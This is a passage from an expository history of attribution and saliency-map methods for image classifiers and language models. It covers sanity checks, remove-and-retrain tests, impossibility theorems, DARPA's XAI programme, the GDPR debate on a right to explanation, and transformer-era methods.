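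The choice of task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. A good map should highlight whichever object determines the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed these tests. Guided backpropagation may have passed because training a whole network to name one object teaches the lower layers to ignore the other, and the method can rebuild only the parts of an image that those layers respond to. This would reconcile the result with the findings of Nie's group, which it seems to contradict.

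Other researchers tried to repair the test. In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström et al. (2023) proposed two new versions. One averages the explanations over several noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes once every weight is random, instead of comparing maps. They report that both are more reliable than the original.

Few critics wanted to drop the check. Binder and colleagues accept it as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights have any effect on the map, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. The 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* similarly describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

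### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the network's accuracy falls. But the network was not trained on images with deleted pixels, so its accuracy may fall for that reason alone. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them remained.

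Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network from scratch. The better the ranking, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. They trained five networks for each setting and used three datasets, one of ImageNet photographs, one of birds and one of food. These are the average accuracies for ImageNet:

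| Pixels ranked by | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

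The first three attribution methods in the table mostly did worse than a random ordering of the pixels. (The paper says they did so at every level of pixel removal and on every dataset, but by its own figures guided backpropagation was slightly better than random when 10% of the pixels were removed.) Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Like SmoothGrad, the two successful methods make many noisy copies of the image, but one averages the squared gradients and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients.

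The treatment of signs partly explains the poor result. The ranking put large positive values first and large negative ones last, although a negative derivative can matter just as much. When the researchers squared the values before ranking them, which has the same effect as dropping the signs, all three methods did slightly better than random. Simonyan's group had dropped the signs in 2013, so the squared version is closer to the saliency map people had been using.

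Another possible reason is redundancy. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can learn to fill in scattered gaps. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image.

A deeper problem is that ROAR tests a new network, not the one that the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves only by the snow behind them, and a faithful map marks the snow. Once the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the animal, and its accuracy may stay high. The map would then score badly on ROAR despite being faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both the change of network and the problem of redundant evidence, but argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative.

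Even a fall in accuracy, or the lack of one, may be misleading. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network an extra clue. If a map marks a dog precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a dog. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leak strongly affects the results. They proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which reduces the leak and uses up to 99% less computation because it needs no retraining. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps.

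This bias makes it harder to interpret Grad-CAM's good results. Hooker's group had not tested Grad-CAM, but it was among the best methods when *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) obtained a similar result on the same dataset. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, while with Grad-CAM it fell much sooner. However, smoothing another method's maps made it perform about as well as Grad-CAM, so some of Grad-CAM's lead may come from its coarse grid.

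### What a complete attribution cannot predict

A mathematical result published in 2022 concerns what people can infer from an attribution, however well somebody computes it. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered someone who sees the numbers and wants to know how the output would change if a feature changed. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

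- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its value for the baseline.
- The method is linear. In a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is moderately flexible.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. The conclusion is that, without strong further assumptions about the data or how the model learned, nobody can be sure the user will do better than random guessing.

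A complete method's attribution for an input is not enough to tell whether increasing that input will raise or lower the model's output. Two single-input models, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², show why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both models. If the input then rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 but g falls to 0.88.

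Bilodeau and colleagues applied the theorem to two common tasks: telling people what they could change to get a different decision, as with the refused credit applicant of 1991, and finding out whether a model relies on a misleading feature, such as snow. They also showed that these methods often lead to wrong answers even for very simple models, which are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

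Attributions can still be correct and useful despite the theorem. A complete attribution still correctly describes how the output for an image differs from the output for the baseline, under the method's own rule for dividing the difference. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or occlusion maps, because they are not complete. The gradient and occlusion maps directly measure the effects of particular changes. The theorem also does not apply when people use a map only to decide what to test next, as the Berlin researchers did with the copyright tag.

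Later papers studied correlated features, which are a particular concern for photographs because neighbouring pixels are so similar. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) starts from the fact that equally good models can differ in which of two correlated features matters more. It proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, complete and stable from one model to the next all at once. Its detailed results are for decision-tree ensembles and a form of linear regression, not convnets.

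### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

By the mid-2020s, the tests of 2017 and 2018 had become standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the randomisation test and the input-shift test. Researchers who build classifiers for practical use now often run a randomisation check and a removal test on their own maps.

Two papers from 2026 show how much the results of a removal test can vary. Each reports a deletion or an insertion score for Grad-CAM, averaged over 200 test images. For deletion, the program removes pixels in order of importance and records the probability of the predicted class. For insertion, it starts from a degraded image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score is the area under the probability curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

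*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) found a large difference between Grad-CAM and random order. Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.081 and an insertion score of 0.888, compared with 0.211 and 0.605 for random order. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants, the two attribution methods had insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925, compared with 0.902 for random order. The paper concludes that the highlighted region is sufficient to support the decision. Because the lead over random order is so small, it would be safer to conclude that almost any scattering of pixels is sufficient, perhaps because the signs of disease are spread over the whole leaf.

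Random order is also an imperfect control for a method like Grad-CAM, because it removes single pixels all over the image, while following Grad-CAM's ranking removes a compact region. Removing a compact region at a random location would be a fairer comparison, since the holes would have a similar shape.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans published in September, warns that results depend on how many pixels the program removes at once, what it replaces them with, and whether it records the probability of the predicted class or the correct one. None of these choices is obviously right, so a method can pass with one setting and fail with another.

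The table brings together the results for the early methods. A dash means that none of the studies discussed here ran the test.

| Method | Input shift | Weight randomisation | Change of class | Removal with retraining | Removal without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | — | Failed (showed the image in an untrained network with pooling) | Failed | — | — |
| Occlusion map | — | Unclear (correlation of 0.49, last layer only) | — | — | — |
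| Gradient | Passed | Passed | Passed | Worse than random with signs, slightly better without | Behind guided backpropagation and LRP |
| Guided backpropagation | Passed | Failed, but passed a modified version | Failed | Mostly worse than random with signs, slightly better without | Ahead of the gradient and integrated gradients |
| CAM | — | — | — | — | — |
| Grad-CAM | — | Passed | — | Did well on small photographs | Ahead of random order |
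| LRP | Failed (basic rule) | Did poorly on similarity | — | — | Ahead of the gradient and integrated gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Depended on the baseline and the shift | Mixed (signs changed, outlines remained) | — | Worse than random with signs, slightly better without | Behind guided backpropagation and LRP |

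## How visual attribution became a research field and outlasted the convnet's lead, 2014 to 2026

In 2013 only a few researchers were making attribution maps of convnets. Four years later the subject had workshops, surveys, shared software and a place in a US military research programme. Vision transformers, a new kind of network, began to challenge convnets in 2020, but researchers adapted existing attribution methods to them and kept publishing. The success of convnets explains the start of this growth well, but it explains less of what happened after 2016, when lawyers and defence officials also wanted explanations, including for systems other than image classifiers.

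### One network on many computers

Zeiler and Fergus had to rebuild AlexNet before they could study it, and their redesigned version took 12 days to train. Later researchers could avoid most of this work by using Caffe, a free program from the University of California, Berkeley. It was first released publicly in December 2013, the same month Simonyan's group published its saliency maps.

Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014), in *Caffe*, wrote that repeating a published result could take a researcher or engineer months. Trained weights alone were not enough, because other groups also needed software that could run and retrain the network. Their comparison of the packages then in use shows that few offered both:

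| Package | Can train a network on a GPU | Comes with a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| cuda-convnet (Krizhevsky's software) | Yes | No |
| DeCAF (Caffe's precursor) | No | Yes |
| OverFeat | No | Yes |
| Theano/Pylearn2 | Yes | No |
| Torch7 | Yes | No |
| Caffe | Yes | Yes |

Caffe's model collection included a version of AlexNet and R-CNN, which finds objects in photographs, both free for academic and non-commercial use. The software classified a photograph in about 2.5 milliseconds on one graphics card, so an occlusion map that needs 625 runs of the network would take about a second and a half.

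Gradient maps were even easier to produce, because each layer's backward step in Caffe already computed derivatives with respect to the layer's inputs as well as its weights.

Shared networks also made results comparable. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used Caffe's variant of AlexNet, with weights that Yosinski's group had already published, so that they could compare their synthesised images with those in recent studies. They considered the variant's top-5 error of 20.1% inconsequentially different from the original's 18.2%. In earlier decades, Klimasauskas, Mørch and Erhan had each trained their own networks, and nobody could easily try a rival method on the same one. The drawback of sharing is that many early findings about "convnets" were established only for AlexNet and a few close relatives.

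The subject matter also helped. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) attributes much of the research activity to the convenience of visual data, which people can interpret without special training. A reader can make little of a list of 150,528 numbers but can take in the same numbers in a second when they are arranged as a picture. This advantage existed before 2012, though. Baehrens and his co-authors displayed their explanations of handwritten digits as pictures in 2010, and few people followed them.

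By the mid-1990s, researchers had plenty of neural networks to explain, but they lacked an accurate one for large photographs that they could all download. In a chart of academic influence by Cardon and colleagues, research on neural networks overtakes research on symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, around that time. The popularity of neural networks therefore can't by itself explain when visual attribution research took off.

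### Workshops, taxonomies and libraries

In June 2016 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York hosted a workshop on visualisation for deep learning. One of its papers, by Grün and colleagues, was an early attempt to put the new methods in order. They complained that comparing the methods had become time-consuming, and sorted them into three classes:

- **Input modification** changes the image and records the effect on the network, as an occlusion map does.
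- **Deconvolutional methods** start from an activation and work back to the pixels. The class includes the deconvnet, gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and CAM.
- **Input reconstruction** produces a new image that excites a unit or reproduces a layer's output.

The first two classes correspond roughly to attribution and the third to feature visualisation, although the Munich group called all three "feature visualization". The methods in their taxonomy come from nine papers, two from 2013, four from 2014 and three from 2015, which shows how small the subject still was. The taxonomy covers only convnets, however, so it leaves out most earlier work.

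They also released FeatureVis, a library that ran many of these methods on any convnet built with the popular MatConvNet toolbox. While using it, they noticed that the colour of the covering square affected which regions seemed important on an occlusion map, so they let users choose the colour or fill the square with random values.

The same conference had a second workshop, on human interpretability in machine learning, where Lipton presented his critique of the word "interpretability". The workshop covered all kinds of models, including those that banks and hospitals use. People who wanted to see inside convnets and people who wanted to justify decisions about customers or patients were now attending the same conference. Three years later, Gunning and Aha (2019) noted in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that many workshops on explainable AI had taken place at conferences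 on machine learning, AI in general and human-computer interaction.

Attribution software also expanded from convnets to other kinds of models. In October 2019 Facebook released Captum, a library for PyTorch, by then one of the main programs for building neural networks. Captum offers integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, occlusion and several other methods through similar commands, and most of them work on networks that do not process images. It also includes the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, which had already done badly in published tests. Users can run either with a few lines of code and may never learn about those tests.

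### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. According to XAITK, a website for explainable-AI software, DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015. The agency called for proposals on 10 August 2016.

DARPA wrote in that call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), that the problem of explainability was "to some extent, the result of AI's success". Older programs reasoned with symbols and could print their steps, but they were expensive to build and failed in messy real-world conditions. The methods that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA's examples include support vector machines and random forests as well as deep networks.

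The call cites Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet among "several small steps towards explainability", and LIME as a way to explain a model from its inputs and outputs alone, so both methods predate the programme's funding. Convnets had also helped to create the demand for explanations. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective applicants, Gunning (2016) illustrated the new age of AI with IBM's Watson and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo used convnets to evaluate Go positions, but Watson, which won a television quiz in 2011, did not depend on them.

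The slides forecast 8 to 12 development teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year, which implies $6.4 million to $24 million a year in total. Eleven such teams started work in May 2017, along with another team that studied the psychology of explanation. Eight of the eleven worked on data analysis, where a typical user would be an intelligence analyst deciding which of a program's recommendations to pursue. Six worked on autonomous systems, including three that did both.

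DARPA judged an explanation by its effect on people. Gunning and Aha describe experiments in which users do a task with a system that gives full, partial or no explanations, or with a conventional system that cannot give any. The evaluators then measure satisfaction, performance, trust, and how well users can predict what the system will do. In the same years, researchers at Google were developing tests of faithfulness, which check whether an explanation accurately describes the model. An explanation that fails such a test might still improve a user's performance, for example by drawing attention to the right part of a photograph.

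Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that the people in their studies formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often kept them. They also found that explanations had to fit the particular situation closely. Both findings count against the idea that one kind of heatmap could serve every user.

The programme had a larger effect on vocabulary. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey of surveys, traces the abbreviation "XAI" to a 2004 paper but reports that the term became popular among researchers only after DARPA adopted it. *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021) notes that the Chinese government also promoted explainable AI in a 2017 national plan.

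DARPA may also have helped keep researchers working on explanations added after training. Its slides include a "notional" graph, not plotted from measurements, on which the most accurate kinds of model are the hardest to explain. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* found hardly any studies that rigorously establish this trade-off, but observed that researchers widely assume it and so prefer explaining existing models to building more transparent ones. DARPA had asked for both kinds of work, but *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) described the programme as largely concerned with explaining single decisions by deep networks after the fact.

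### The right to an explanation

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Other articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that these provisions would in effect let people demand an explanation of a decision about them. A company that broke the rules could face a fine of €20 million or 4% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. Goodman and Flaxman presented the paper at the ICML workshop on human interpretability, and told computer scientists that the law gave them an opportunity to design better algorithms. They thought an adequate explanation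 would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, and that neural networks were perhaps the hardest models to explain this way.

Other legal scholars disagreed. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019) summarises another Oxford group's argument that the regulation falls short of such a right. On their reading, a person would have to show that the decision had significant consequences, could ask only after it was made, and would have to opt out of automated processing explicitly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) also denies that the GDPR contains a legally binding right to explanation. It proposes telling people what would need to change for them to get a different result, which does not require looking inside the model. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) asked whether a right to better decisions might serve people better.

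The EU's highest court has since ruled largely in favor of explanation, in the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. In the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union stated that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the company had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

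That suggestion is close to the sensitivity analysis that Klimasauskas demonstrated on a credit application in 1991. By the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably answer this kind of question without further assumptions. The legal debate has created demand for explanations, but mostly of decisions based on income, debts and similar records, as in the Austrian customer's case, rather than on images.

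### Which motives came first

The motives stated in the early papers suggest that law, medicine and military funding did not cause the rise of visual attribution. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to understand convnets and design better ones. The two convnet papers at the visualisation workshop in June 2016 gave much the same reasons. Nguyen and his co-authors wrote that the success of deep networks had "motivated efforts to better understand the inner workings", and that such understanding helps people improve the networks. Grün's group wanted to know what a network had learned and why it sometimes failed. Neither paper cited a legal duty or patient safety as a reason for the work.

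Medicine and trust became motives for attribution research with LIME in February 2016, followed by data protection law in June and military needs in August. In November 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed transportation, medicine, finance and law alongside security and the military. The 2023 survey of visual models opens with forensics, surveillance, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. These motives came too late to explain the methods of 2013, though they probably account for much of the money and attention that followed.

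Some of these legal rules were older than AlexNet. Goodman and Flaxman acknowledge that the EU's 1995 data protection directive already restricted automated decisions. For almost two decades, such rules led to very little research on attribution maps. Law had not been enough to start the field, but it could enlarge it once there were accurate image classifiers to explain.

The order of motives is still imperfect evidence. Authors give reasons that suit their readers, and a paper for computer vision specialists would stress accuracy. A researcher may also have worked on attribution because of a medical project and never mentioned the project.

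### Counting papers and citations

Publication counts might separate these causes better, but no reliable yearly count of papers on visual attribution seems to exist. *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* reports that searches for "Explainable AI" jumped from 2016 and that publications rose over the years, but it gives no yearly figures. Those trends cover explanations of every kind of model. They also partly reflect the spread of DARPA's name for the subject, which a 2014 paper on saliency maps would not have used.

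A better search would be hard to design. Cardon and colleagues used more than a dozen search terms just to find publications on neural networks. A search for attribution would have to include "saliency", "relevance", "sensitivity" and "visualising", which all have other common meanings. "Saliency map" would also bring in decades of research on where people look. Researchers would then have to compare the count with the growth of machine learning as a whole, because the number of papers on a subject can grow tenfold while its share of the field stays the same.

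Citation counts for the two main forerunners, Erhan's 2009 report and the Baehrens paper of 2010, have similar problems. No one appears to have published a reliable series covering the years before and after 2012. Even a perfect series would include only two or three years before AlexNet, when both works were new and would have had few citations anyway. A steep rise afterwards could mean that convnets had revived interest in them, or only that Simonyan's widely read paper cited both. A fairer test would compare them with other classifier papers from the same years that had similar citation counts by 2012, to see whether these two gained more citations afterwards.

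### Attribution without convolution

Google researchers introduced the vision transformer in October 2020. The paper's first author, Alexey Dosovitskiy, had helped invent guided backpropagation in Freiburg six years earlier. After training on about 300 million images, the model matched or beat the best convnets on ImageNet. The spread of transformers provides a different kind of test for attribution, which should have declined if it had depended on convolution.

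A vision transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, each 16 pixels square, and turns every patch into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one more token to collect the evidence for the label. In each layer, every token takes in information from all the others in proportion to a set of attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The network calculates new weights for each image, and every layer uses several sets of them, called heads, in parallel.

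Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME do not require convolution, so they needed no change for vision transformers. Grad-CAM works if the user puts the tokens back in their 14-by-14 grid. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation did not transfer as well, because their rules apply to ReLUs and the standard vision transformer uses a smoother function.

Attention weights show how much each patch passes on to the extra token, so they looked like a ready-made explanation. But they do not show whether that information raised or lowered a class score, and they are the same for every class. A patch may also receive a large weight and still have little effect on the output.

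Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv University addressed this in a paper published in 2021. They combined LRP with gradients. For each layer, their method computes

Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, G × R)

R is the relevance that an LRP-style backward pass assigns to each attention weight, G is the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, and the two are multiplied entry by entry. The identity matrix I represents the information that each token carries forward unchanged. Multiplying the matrices for all the layers gives each patch's total influence on the extra token, and those 196 values form the map.

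The same researchers soon published a simpler version that uses the attention weights in place of R. Suppose the extra token gives patch A a weight of 0.8 and patch B a weight of 0.2, and the derivatives of the "dog" score are −1 and 3. Attention alone would highlight A. Multiplying each weight by its derivative gives −0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, and the method discards the negative product, leaving only B as evidence for "dog". The "cat" score would have different derivatives and therefore produce a different map.

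Almost every part of this method came from work on convnets. LRP supplied the backward pass, Grad-CAM had already combined gradients with a coarse grid, and guided backpropagation had discarded negative signals. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* mentions later work that extends LRP and related methods to transformers.

Transformers replaced convolution but left the other conditions for attribution research in place. People can still download trained models, compute gradients through them and read a map of a photograph at a glance. The survival of attribution after 2020 suggests that these conditions mattered more than convolution, but it cannot show whether the field would have started if convnets had not met them first.

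### Language models and current practice

Researchers applied attribution to language models in much the same way, using tokens (words or parts of words) in place of image patches. Captum added tools for language model attribution in 2023. The gradient at each token is a list of hundreds or thousands of derivatives, which researchers usually reduce to one number. The results are harder to read than a heatmap because the model makes a new prediction for every token it writes. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt has at least 200,000 attributions, one for each pair of prompt and answer tokens.

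A more basic problem is that the important step may not correspond to anything in the input. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, including Olah, studied how a language model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An ordinary attribution could show that "capital" and "Dallas" influenced the answer, "Austin", but not that the model had first worked out "Texas", a word that is not in the prompt.

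To find such steps, they trained a second model to re-express the first one's activations as features that people can more easily interpret. They drew an "attribution graph" that shows how much each feature contributes to later ones. The strength of each connection is a feature's activation multiplied by its direct effect on the later feature, with the attention weights held fixed. This resembles the older method of multiplying the gradient by the input. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

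Many researchers who study language models now prefer to explain a model through its internal features and check the explanation by changing those features. Some computer vision researchers have turned to models that are easier to interpret from the start. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses only those predictions to choose the species. A person can correct a wrong concept and see whether the predicted species changes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for "an overdue paradigm shift" in its subtitle.

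People who build image classifiers for practical use have been slower to move on from methods like Grad-CAM. The 2026 papers on Bangla sign language and on plant diseases both used it. These are only two examples, and there is no census of which methods people use. But Grad-CAM has a clear appeal, since it needs little computation and produces a picture that a farmer or a doctor can read.
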